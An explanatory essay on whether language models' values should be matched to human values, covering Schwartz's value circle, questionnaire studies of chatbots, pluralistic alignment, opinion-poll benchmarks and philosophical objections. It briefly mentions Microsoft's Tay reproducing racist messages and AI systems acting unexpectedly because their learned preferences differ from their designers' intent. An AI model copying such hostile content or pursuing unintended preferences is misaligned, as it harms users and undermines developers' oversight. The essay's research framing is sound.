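# Should language models' values be matched to human values, and whose values would that be?

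## Human values, value profiles and value structure

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chatbots built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, questions that facts alone cannot settle. They ask whether to take the better job or stay near ageing parents, or whether a country should admit more immigrants. Most answers to such questions give some considerations more weight than others. Researchers have therefore started to measure which considerations a model favours, often by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists wrote for people and comparing its answers with survey data. Some of them treat closeness to the human pattern as a goal for developers. Whether it should be a goal is partly a matter of ethics and politics, but stating the question clearly requires some psychology, because "value" and "human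 pattern" have technical senses in this work.

### What a basic value is

Much of the research on language models takes its definition of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) defines a basic value as a goal that holds across situations, varies in importance, and serves as a guiding principle in the life of a person or group. One example is what Schwartz calls achievement, the goal of succeeding by the standards of one's society, which applies in sport, at work and elsewhere. Wanting to win a particular match is too specific to be a value, and so is an attitude, because it concerns a particular object or policy.

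People rank their values by importance, and their actions depend on the relative importance of several values at once (Schwartz, 2022). Nearly every act promotes one value and works against another. Someone who gives up a day's climbing to spend Sunday with a lonely neighbour values both, but the choice shows which matters more to them. People seldom notice their values until two of them conflict.

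Schwartz derives his list from three needs: those of individuals as biological organisms, the need to coordinate with other people, and the need of groups to survive and do well. Because these needs are universal, he expects people everywhere to recognise the same values, even while they disagree about the order. (A language model has no body to feed and no group to keep alive. The derivation gives no reason to expect the same list in a machine, except by way of the human text from which the machine learned.)

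### The Schwartz circle

The original theory, from 1992, has ten values. The refined theory of 2012 divides the same ground into 19.

| Original value | Goal | Values in the refined theory | Broad group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Self-direction in thought; in action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | Stimulation | Openness to change |
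| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Hedonism | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | Achievement | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Control over people and resources | Dominance; resources; face (one's public image) | Self-enhancement, with face on the border of conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability | Personal security; societal security | Conservation |
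| Tradition | Respect for inherited customs and religion | Tradition; humility | Conservation, with humility on the border of self-transcendence |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break norms | Conformity to rules; conformity to other people | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Caring; dependability | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Concern; nature; tolerance | Self-transcendence |

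The rows form a ring, so universalism in the bottom row is next to self-direction in the top row. A person can often pursue neighbouring values in a single action, while pursuing one value tends to make it harder to pursue those far from it on the ring. For example, defying authority serves both self-direction and stimulation but conflicts with conformity. People do hold opposed values, but they act on them at different times or in different settings.

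The ring has two oppositions. Openness to change, the wish for independence and new experience, lies opposite conservation, the wish for order and for keeping things as they are. Conservation here does not include protecting the natural environment, which belongs to universalism, on another part of the ring. Self-enhancement, the pursuit of one's own success and dominance, lies opposite self-transcendence, concern for the welfare of others. Schwartz also explains the order by whether values concern outcomes for oneself or for other people or institutions, and by whether they express growth or protect the self against anxiety and threat.

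*A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) treats the ring of values as a continuum that researchers may divide into as many or as few values as they find useful, much as people divide up the circle of colours. Finer divisions sometimes reveal differences that a single score, such as one for "security", would hide. In a study of Italy, Spain and Germany that Schwartz and colleagues cite, people who prized the security of society tended strongly to think immigration harmful, but the importance they gave to their own safety did not predict this view.

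Schwartz and colleagues tested the 19-value version of the ring on 6,059 people in ten countries, about two thirds of them university students, and the predicted order largely held. In earlier data from one of Schwartz's questionnaires, though, universalism and benevolence had changed places in about half the samples. The four broad groups seem more reliable. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* that these groups emerge "with great regularity" from human answers.

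The theory predicts that people who rate tradition unusually high will tend to rate stimulation unusually low, but not that everyone ranks the values alike. A correlation measures such a tendency on a scale from −1 (one score always falls as the other rises) to 1 (the two always rise together). The 19 values form 171 pairs, and the value-correlation matrix is a table of all their correlations. It records what psychologists call value structure, meaning which values tend to rise and fall together across respondents and which tend to move in opposite directions. When the values are plotted as points on a plane, with highly correlated ones close together, human data roughly form Schwartz's ring.

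### From a questionnaire to a profile

Researchers usually measure the 19 values with the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read 57 one-sentence portraits of imaginary people, three for each value, and rate how similar each person is to themselves on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One of the hedonism portraits is "It is important to her to have a good time". The format is deliberately indirect because Schwartz reasons that people who have never put their values into abstract words can still recognise them when comparing themselves with somebody else.

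Researchers average the three ratings for each value to get 19 raw scores. They then centre the scores by subtracting the respondent's average rating from each one, because some people rate everything highly. Suppose Ana gives hedonism a 5 and averages 5 across the questionnaire, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3. Ana's centred score is 0 and Ben's is +1, so hedonism ranks higher among Ben's priorities even though Ana gave it a higher rating. The centred scores make up a respondent's value profile. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) uses profiles of this kind from 959 Americans.

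*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, by Schwartz and Cieciuch, is the largest test of the questionnaire, with answers from 53,472 people in 32 language versions. The questionnaire measured 15 of the 19 values reliably in the vast majority of groups and two more in most groups. Studies of language models have since used these answers as the human data to which they compare a model.

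*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) did so with six models. In the basic instruction, the researchers told the model to rate from 1 to 6 how much each described person "is like you", "without elaborating on your reasoning", and all 57 portraits followed in the same conversation. They repeated this 300 times for each model at each of two settings for the randomness of its output. Under the basic instruction, a model's answers either barely differed between conversations, unlike those of 300 people, or were inconsistent within a conversation, with different answers to portraits of the same value. So the researchers also used persona prompting, which means telling the model to answer as a person with a given surname, a person of a given age and occupation, or a person who cares about, say, "obeying all rules and laws". The variety in any "population" of answers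 produced this way comes as much from the researchers' list of personas as from the model.

It is also unclear what "like you" can mean for a program. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) use "values" to mean systematic patterns in a model's responses, without implying anything about experience or inner states. They leave open whether such a pattern measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

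### How training shapes the answers

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of books, articles and web pages. The resulting base model can continue a sermon or a party manifesto equally well. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Typically, the model first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and developers then train it towards the kinds of answer that people or automatic scorers prefer (preference optimisation).

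Post-training seems to shape a model's values mostly through the examples used in supervised fine-tuning. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances through post-training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. It found that supervised fine-tuning largely set the stances, often very early, and that later preference training on standard data changed them little. The same base model became more neutral on immigration after training on one popular data set and more supportive after training on another. If the examples lean towards one group's opinions, the model may lean even further. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this for questions that the training had covered.

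*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports experiments suggesting that the assistant character comes mainly from helpful human characters already present in base models, with traits such as being an AI added later. Yet post-training also seems to make models less accurate at predicting human behavior. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well models predict participants' choices in hundreds of psychological experiments, and post-trained models did worse than their base models in almost every direct comparison. The average effect was small, around a tenth of a standard deviation, but it was larger in newer models. The experiments cover far more than values, so they bear on value matching only indirectly.

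### Three ways to match

Making a model "match human values" could mean making its average value profile equal the human average. It could also mean matching the value distribution, so that the model's profiles vary as people's do, with the same share of traditionalists, adventurers and so on. Or it could mean matching the value structure, so that the same values rise and fall together in the model as in people.

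An invented example shows how much these can differ. A town has 100 residents, and for simplicity there are only four values. A model answers the same questionnaire 100 times.

| | Stimulation | Self-direction | Tradition | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 residents | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The other 50 residents | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Town average** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 50 runs of the model | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
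| The other 50 runs | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| **Model average** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The model reproduces the town's average value profile exactly, but no resident answers anything like that average. The residents form two distinct groups, and every run of the model produces a profile between them. The model also gets the value structure wrong. Residents who value stimulation more tend to value self-direction more and tradition less, while the model's answers show the opposite pattern.

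Suppose a small change stretched the model's scores so that half its runs gave 5, 3, 5, 3 and the other half gave 3, 5, 3, 5. Each value would then get a 5 half the time and a 3 half the time, as in the town. Anyone checking one value at a time would miss the fault, even though no run would resemble a resident. Only matching whole profiles, in the right proportions, ensures that both the averages and the structure match.

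Value structures can also match when value profiles differ. If every rating for tradition and conformity in the town's answers were one point lower, all the correlations would stay the same, but the average resident would put independence well above obedience. A model could likewise rank power above benevolence and still have a perfect ring. A high structural similarity score, which measures how closely a model's structure resembles the human one, is therefore not enough to show that the model's priorities are decent, or even common.

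Real models can also match people on one of these measures but not another. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), training models on answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, made them 8 to 15 percentage points better at predicting people's answers but narrowed the spread of their own. The most accurate model kept half of the human spread. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues queried 106 models many thousands of times each and treated every model as a cloud of profiles. Of the 21 models they present as representative, 11 had a tighter cloud than any national group in the same survey. Rozen and colleagues found that many models ranked the values much as people do under most prompts, but the correlations between values were close to the human ones under some prompts and far from them under others.

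A further complication is that some of the structure lies in the language. Pellert and colleagues compared the values using only the wording of the 57 portraits, with no respondents. They converted the wording into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then removed what all the portraits had in common. The resulting similarities accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in how similar the values are to one another in human data. A model could therefore reproduce part of the Schwartz circle by learning what the words mean, without anything like a human's experience of conflicting goals.

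A developer who wants to match human values has to decide whether the average, the distribution or the structure of those values should be a target at all, or whether a model's values should meet some other standard. To use any of the three as a target, the developer needs answers from particular people. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 models with a structure extracted from 35 people, and describes that structure as a reference for that instrument and sample rather than a universal morality. A data set of 53,472 people is far larger, but a developer who trains towards it has still chosen those people over everyone else.

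## The case for matching the population

One answer is that an AI's values should be those of the people who have to live with it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave a version of this answer in an interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. According to Fortune (2025), he wants ChatGPT to reflect a "weighted average of humanity's moral view" and not his own beliefs. He said that philosophers and ethicists currently advise on a written code of behaviour for the model, but that he and OpenAI's board have the last word and he is the person to hold accountable.

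Most researchers who take this side want a model to reflect the whole spread of opinion, including disagreements, rather than an average.

### Representation

Many people now ask a handful of models contested questions, and a developer cannot stay neutral by having its model refuse to answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) point out that any response to a question with no correct answer expresses some opinion, and they count a refusal as a response. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* that a model that over-represents certain opinions risks "promoting hegemonic worldviews and homogenizing people's perspectives and beliefs". A slanted newspaper has rivals with other slants, but a few models trained on similar text and similar feedback may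 all share the same one.

One argument for matching a model's values to a population's is that outsiders can check the match. Anyone who can query the model and read a poll of that population can find out whether the two give similar answers. If a company's staff choose the values instead, outsiders can't easily tell whether those values are good, or even agree on what would count as good.

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that preference training, the usual method, treats disagreement between people as noise because it assumes that there is an average human preference to fit. They regard the disagreement as information. They want AI systems to "reflect and support the diversity amongst humans and their values", partly for the practical reasons that people deliberate better when they meet a range of ideas and that unfairness grows when many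 decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three possible meanings of "reflecting diversity." The example in the last column comes from Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) research review, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. In it, a city is considering whether to expand its car-free streets, and its residents hold three views.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | On car-free streets |
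|---|---|---|
| Overton | Sets out every reasonable answer | Explains the cases for expanding broadly, for expanding with exemptions and for leaving things as they are |
| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a view that someone specifies | Argues from the needs of people with limited mobility, when asked to |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as the population does | Favours broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% and no change 20%, if residents divide that way |

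(The Overton window is a term from political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of the population would agree with it.)

Distributional pluralism is the goal that most directly makes the population the standard. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

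$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is one possible answer and $g$ is the group of people who serve as the reference. The left side is the probability that the model gives that answer, and the right side is the share of the group that gives it. Training or adjusting a model until the two sides agree is distributional matching.

Under this formula, if a thousand residents each ask the model about car-free streets, around 500 will hear that the city should expand them broadly and around 200 that it should change nothing. The answers together represent the city, but each resident hears only one view, chosen more or less at random. Overton pluralism seems to serve the individual better. Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is unwelcome in some uses and that a single model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions of pluralism.

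A defender can reply that the original worry was about society as a whole. A lottery in the city's own proportions should leave the balance of opinion roughly unchanged, whereas a model that always recommends the same policy would push everyone toward it. That is fair, but a model could also report the public's values accurately, without having to share them, by listing the three views and how many residents hold each. Sorensen and colleagues suggest something close to this to avoid making fringe and majority views look equally well supported.

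### From opinion polls to a target

Santurkar and colleagues measured this kind of match in 2023. They built a data set, OpinionQA, of 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects from abortion to automation, taken from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the possible answers with the answers of the American public and of 60 groups within it.

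Their score takes account of the order of the answers. If everybody in a poll answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer than one that answers "not at all". So they calculate how much probability has to move, and how many steps along the scale, to turn one set of answers into the other. This quantity is the Wasserstein distance, $W$. The score for a set of questions $Q$ is

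$$A = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two distributions of answers and $N$ is the number of options. A perfect match scores 1.

Suppose a model always recommends broad expansion on the car-free streets question. Matching the residents' answers would mean moving 0.3 of its probability one step and 0.2 two steps, for a total of 0.7. Dividing by 2 and subtracting from 1 gives a score of 0.65. A model that picks among the three answers at random scores 0.85, so a model can score well by spreading its answers evenly as well as by resembling the residents. Ada, the smaller of OpenAI's two base models in the study, scored highest of all nine models with every political and income group that Santurkar and colleagues list, possibly because its answers were more evenly spread.

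Even so, every model was further from the views of the public as a whole than any of the 60 groups was. On most topics, the gap between model and public was about as wide as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people, and all nine models represented some groups poorly, including widowed people and those over 65. The newest model, text-davinci-003, usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. It gave President Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which is close to a caricature of his supporters' views.

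Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, extended the method to other countries. They tested one of Anthropic's models on 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey. Its answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the polls, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose that answer.

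Telling the model to answer as a Russian moved its answers towards Russian opinion overall, but sometimes too far. In that role, it called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 74% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians. When the questions were in Russian, its answers were still closer to another country's opinions than to Russia's. These models are several generations old, so the figures are poor evidence about current ones. But they explain why the idea of matching the population caught on, since they showed that anyone could measure a bias that people had only vaguely suspected.

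Neither team proposed the public's answers as a target. Santurkar and colleagues describe their work as a probe, "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". They write that an exact match with American opinion might be undesirable because the model could copy people's prejudices too. One set of answers also cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Durmus and colleagues likewise make no "definitive claims about ideal levels of cultural representation".

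Sorensen and colleagues argue that in many cases developers may want to increase a model's pluralism as well as measure it. They also think ordinary post-training works against distributional pluralism. During pre-training, a model does best by giving each continuation about as often as human writers do, which is a rough form of distributional matching. Post-training rewards preferred answers and doesn't push the model toward this matching.

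To test this, they compared base models with their post-trained versions on questions from the data set of Durmus and colleagues, using a measure on which 0 means identical distributions. After post-training, the distance between Google's Gemma and the American public rose from 0.36 to 0.52. It also rose for the other model families, though only slightly for GPT-3. They put the distance between American and Japanese opinion at 0.26, so even the base models were not a close match.

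By October 2026, some researchers were treating matching the population as an objective. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that tied one of the three kinds of pluralism to an identifiable group of people. Because some of these works pursue more than one goal or use more than one group, they produce 38 entries, of which 18 are for distributional pluralism and four for Overton pluralism. Several methods now go well beyond the 2023 probe by training models directly on the distribution of survey answers.

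Wu and Bodhwani also set a stricter standard than the early studies for what a match proves. Survey percentages have sampling error, and a model's "distribution" depends on whether researchers measure the probability of each answer letter, sample many answers or ask the model to estimate percentages. A small overall gap can also hide a missing answer. If a group divides 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers and a model predicts 70, 30 and 0, only a tenth of the probability is misplaced, but the model omits the answer that one person in ten gave.

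### Structure and predictability

To match a model to the average or distribution of human values, a developer must choose a population, and populations disagree. Matching the structure of values, or how they relate to one another, might avoid this problem. Schwartz's circular arrangement of values recurs, at least roughly, in samples from many countries, even where their average priorities differ. A developer who copied only this pattern would not have to prefer any one country's ranking.

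However, models with very different priorities can all fit the ring, so somebody has to choose the priorities on other grounds. Matching the structure is neutral between cultures because it leaves open most of what they disagree about.

A better reason to want a human-like structure is that it might make a model easier to predict. People have a lifetime's practice in guessing which values go together. Someone who hears a colleague defend an old custom can guess fairly well what that colleague thinks about obeying rules. If a model's values were related in the same way, users and developers could get a reasonable idea of its other values from a few of its answers. Otherwise, the usual guesses would fail, perhaps in situations that nobody had tested.

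Zheng and colleagues argue for looking at the structure of values, because two models can give similar answers to separate questions and still have different priorities when they have to choose. The researchers had people and models sort the same 140 moral statements into nine columns by priority. The top column held only eight statements, so nobody could rate everything as important. They connect structure with known failures in which AI systems behave unexpectedly because the preferences they learned differ from the ones their designers intended. This connection is a reason for concern, but the experiments do not establish it, because they compare rankings and do not test whether models with a more human structure behave more predictably. Zheng and colleagues also warn that stated values may not carry over into behaviour.

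*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* offers more practical support. It describes a way to steer a model by shifting its internal activity towards a chosen value. Steering towards one value also moves the response towards that value's neighbours on the ring and away from its opposites, so a developer who knows the ring can anticipate some of the side effects.

The argument has a gap, though, because value structure is a pattern across many respondents, while users need to predict how one assistant behaves when two values conflict. An assistant that gave exactly the same value profile every time would have no such structure. In people, this structure and individual behavior are plausibly linked, since Schwartz explains the ring by the conflicts each person faces when acting. We would need separate evidence that they are also linked in a model.

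### Simulating people is a different purpose

Some of the interest in human-like structure comes from social scientists who would like to try out surveys and experiments on simulated respondents. These respondents need to resemble people, regardless of how an assistant should behave. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) tell a model to imagine that it is a person who greatly values power, tradition, or another of Schwartz's ten original values, and then give it psychological questionnaires. They combine the answers into an artificial population. Because earlier research found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, one version of the population represents this group with answers from the model without a value prompt. They consider the results promising and present them as support for simulating psychological experiments.

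A simulated population has to include people who crave dominance over others, or it will mislead the researchers who use it. But that doesn't mean a chatbot should crave dominance in the same proportion of its conversations. Sorensen and colleagues argue for distributional pluralism mainly with research uses in mind, such as piloting surveys and modelling a population's views, and they doubt that it suits customer support. So evidence that a model simulates people well suggests that it is useful for research, but gives little support for matching an assistant's values to the population's.

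### A population norm as a yardstick

Other researchers do use the human pattern to judge assistants. In *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (2024), Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues examined the chatbots Bard, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with mental health care in mind. They told each chatbot that its creators had designed it to have a certain personality, and asked it to rate how well each of the 57 portraits in Schwartz's questionnaire fitted what the creators wanted. They did this ten times per chatbot and compared the average ratings with the midpoint of the scores from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 49 cultural groups.

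Compared with this midpoint, all four chatbots gave more weight to universalism and less to achievement, power and face, and three gave more to self-direction. The researchers then posed two dilemmas from mental health care, one between universalism and power and the other between self-direction and tradition. The chatbots chose universalism and self-direction in all 80 responses.

Hadar-Shoval and colleagues treat distance from the human midpoint as an alignment problem. They describe the chatbots' profiles as biased and call for better training "to instill comprehensive human values". They worry that a chatbot that ranks universalism far above power might accept whatever a patient says when a therapist would set goals. One that ranks self-direction far above tradition might give too much weight to the patient's autonomy and too little to the family. They also worry that patients, who can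 ask a human therapist about his or her values, may take a chatbot's advice to be neutral.

The worries are reasonable, but moving chatbots to the midpoint is an odd way to address them. A chatbot with average values would still be a poor match for a devout patient and for a fiercely independent one. Both would be better off with a chatbot that could adapt to them, an approach called steerable pluralism. It is also doubtful that therapists should have average values. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues cite a survey of psychotherapists in 12 European countries in which those who put more weight on self-transcendence and openness to change reported less burnout. Universalism belongs to the first of these groups of values and self-direction to the second, so on these two values the chatbots differed from the midpoint in the same direction as the less burnt-out therapists.

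The dilemmas also complicate the argument from predictability. The chatbots' profiles were unlike the human midpoint, yet they predicted every choice. This was an easy test, because the dilemmas were designed around the values on which the chatbots differed most from people. The chatbots' values also didn't follow the ring closely. Benevolence and conformity are neighbours in Schwartz's theory, but they were strongly negatively correlated across the 40 completed questionnaires. With only four chatbots, such correlations mostly reflect differences between products. Still, knowing a model's profile seems to help predict its choices even when the profile is unusual.

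### Limits on what to match

Nobody in this debate seems to want a model that copies everything people think. Altman told Carlson that ChatGPT should not help anyone build biological weapons. Sorensen and colleagues concede that a distributionally pluralistic model would repeat a common opinion often even if it were harmful, and suggest limiting the match to reasonable answers. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) want explicit limits based on safety, rights and the field in which the system works. They add that existing inequalities shape what a population believes, so a model that copies those beliefs faithfully may preserve old exclusions.

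Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that such limits have to come before any weighing of preferences. If a developer adds safety, legality and helpfulness into one score, enough helpfulness can outweigh a serious violation. In one of their examples, a hospital manager wants a quick briefing about a suspected data leak. However useful the briefing would be, it must not expose patients' private information.

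If the developer rules out some answers as harmful, the model no longer matches the population exactly. Suppose 60 per cent of the public favours one answer, 30 per cent a second and 10 per cent a third, and the developer rules out the third. The model should then give the first two about 67 and 33 per cent of the time. The difference hardly matters with one small exclusion, but the more answers the developer rules out, the more the result depends on the developer's judgement, which matching the population was supposed to replace.

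A defender of matching can say that the public would approve of the limits if asked. That is surely true for biological weapons. It is much less certain when a majority would deny a minority some right, and a developer who refuses to match the majority in that case needs a reason from outside the survey.

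## The case for a standard that does not depend on what people hold

A reason of that kind has to hold whether or not most people accept it. In 1838 Pennsylvania denied Black men the vote, after a constitutional convention had backed the change by 77 votes to 45. People who condemn the decision today think it was wrong even though most of the delegates voted for it. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker use the case in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) to argue that voting may be the best way to make political decisions and still be a poor test of what is right.

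### From "is" to "ought"

The argument for an independent standard usually starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume's observation that facts alone never settle what anyone ought to do. On this argument, a survey of what people value can't by itself settle which values a language model ought to have.

1. A survey of values records what people hold, which is a fact about them.
2. No conclusion about what ought to be done follows from facts alone.
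3. "This AI ought to have these values" is a conclusion about what ought to be done.
4. So it does not follow from the survey.

In a cruder example, Kim and colleagues say that we cannot infer that lying is ethical from "few people tell the truth". The premise gives no reason to believe the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true. Their general rule is that if a normative conclusion (one about what is good, or what someone should do) rests wholly on its premises, at least one of them must be normative too.

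A high structural similarity score, or any other measure of closeness to people, is good news only once someone has explained why closeness is good. The surveyed values could still be the right ones. The same requirement also applies to every rival standard, since someone who wants an AI to be honest needs a normative premise as much as someone who wants it to be typical.

More data about people's choices would not help, because the same choice can have different motives. Spizzirri (2026) points out in *The Specification Trap* that a preference for one answer over another may express a deep commitment, a passing whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding, and the recorded choice looks the same in each case. A developer can assume a framework, for example that everyone has a utility function (a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes), and use the data to fill in the details. Spizzirri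 argues that this only moves the problem, because choosing the framework is already a normative commitment.

### Imitation and anchoring

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways of giving a machine values. In mimetic alignment, the machine imitates what people do, prefer or say, including in surveys. Anchored alignment ties its behaviour to intrinsic values, such as honesty, fairness and health, which are valuable in themselves. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in cases where moral philosophers commonly allow lying, such as to a gunman about where his intended victim is.

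Kim and colleagues' main example of imitation going wrong is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter to learn from the people who talked to it. Users sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it began to produce similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down. A robot wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians did better, but only because the pedestrians around it behaved well. They suggest that the same method would have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

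The approach they favour uses both methods, but for different purposes. Suppose a driver pushes into a stream of traffic from a side street without waiting for a gap. In some parts of the world other drivers think this is wrong, while in others they expect it and make room. A principle against acting in ways that could not work if everybody did the same will give different verdicts in the two places, because local drivers' attitudes are among the facts it has to consider, but the principle itself does not come from popular opinion. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment, not as its final standard. On this view, value surveys remain useful, but a developer would not train a model to reproduce them.

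### Can a further premise close the gap?

People who favour matching can accept all of this and add the missing normative premise, most obviously that machines ought to have our values. This makes the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues think the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want to have all the values they observe in one another. For instance, most people cheat a little, but few would want a machine that cheats as often.

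A better premise is that people are owed representation. It does not require anyone's values to be correct, since a citizen can be owed a vote even when she is wrong about the question on the ballot. But this makes it a more direct argument for giving people a say than for copying their values into a chatbot. Voters are owed a say in how tax inspectors do their job, but it doesn't follow that inspectors should share the average voter's attitude to tax evasion. The premise also limits what a majority may do. Black Pennsylvanians were owed representation too, and a machine that copied the convention's values would have helped deny it to them.

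The premise that would justify matching most directly is that the majority is usually right. Here there is a mathematical result to go on.

### When majorities are right

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and each person independently has the same chance $p$ of choosing the correct one. If $n$ people vote, and $n$ is odd so that they cannot tie, the chance that the majority is right is

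$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If three people are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three are right with probability 0.216 and exactly two with probability 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them. A larger group makes the majority more reliable still, or less reliable if each person is right less than half the time.

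| Chance that each person is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 11 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

If each person is somewhat more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. This happens on factual questions. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. A bigger poll on that subject would only make people more confident in the wrong answer.

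We cannot use a survey to measure $p$ on moral questions. To find out how often people are right about punishment or the treatment of animals, for example, we would already have to know the right answers from some source other than the vote. So the premise that majorities are usually right cannot replace an independent standard, because checking the premise requires one.

The theorem also does not support distributional matching. If 60 per cent of people are right, a model that copies their proportions is right 60 per cent of the time, however many people the survey covers. Surveying more people makes the model more likely to be right only if it always gives the majority's answer.

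The assumption of independence matters as much as the value of $p$. In a society where everyone grows up with the same tradition, that tradition might help on seven questions in ten, giving each person an 80 per cent chance of being right, and mislead on the other three, leaving each person a 20 per cent chance. Each person would then be right 62 per cent of the time overall. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 such people would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. With the shared tradition, the majority would be right only about 70 per cent of the time, and polling a million people would not improve that.

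### Errors with a common origin

Evolution may have given all humans errors of this kind. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that the origin of human values is a reason to distrust them. They adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that she once took a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence (one baobab species is native to Australia), but she no longer has a good reason to hold it.

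An evolutionary debunking argument replaces the pill with natural selection. Its premises are that selection shaped some or all of our values, and that selection does not track moral truth, because it favours whatever helps organisms survive and reproduce. Its conclusion is that we lack justification for those values, which does not mean that they are false.

The claim about origins fits well with the theory behind many value surveys. Schwartz traces the values that people everywhere recognise to the needs of survival and cooperation. If he is right, the shared human pattern would have appeared whether or not it was good, so finding it in 49 cultural groups is no evidence that a machine ought to have it.

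How damaging the argument is depends on how many values it applies to. Dale and Saad mention philosophers who use it only against particular values, such as retribution, self-interest or the preference for our own species, and who think that impartial concern for everyone's welfare survives it. If they are right, a developer should discount some of what a survey records, perhaps by leaving out preferences that rest on hostility to outsiders. Other philosophers apply the argument to all moral values, which would undermine matching and anchoring equally, since our conviction that honesty matters has the same origins as our other moral convictions. Telling the AI to follow "the true moral theory" would not avoid the problem, because choosing that instruction is also a moral judgement.

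Some philosophers answer that evolution can hardly have misled us about morality if moral truths depend on human attitudes, much as the rules of etiquette do. Dale and Saad doubt that this answer removes the whole problem. Even if moral truth is whatever people would settle on after full reflection, evolution may have given us particular convictions that would not survive that reflection.

They call the standing of these arguments extremely controversial, but a fairly good argument should lower our confidence in the values it counts against, even if it is unsound. Because a mistaken change of values in a powerful AI could be catastrophic, they want such systems to err towards changing their values too little and to stay open to correction by people.

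### Better judges

If the population's present values are unreliable, a developer might turn to people whose moral judgement is better than average. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson built a system, described by Kim and colleagues, that learned general principles from professional ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. The Andersons followed the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that the moral convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" are the data of ethics, as observations are the data of science.

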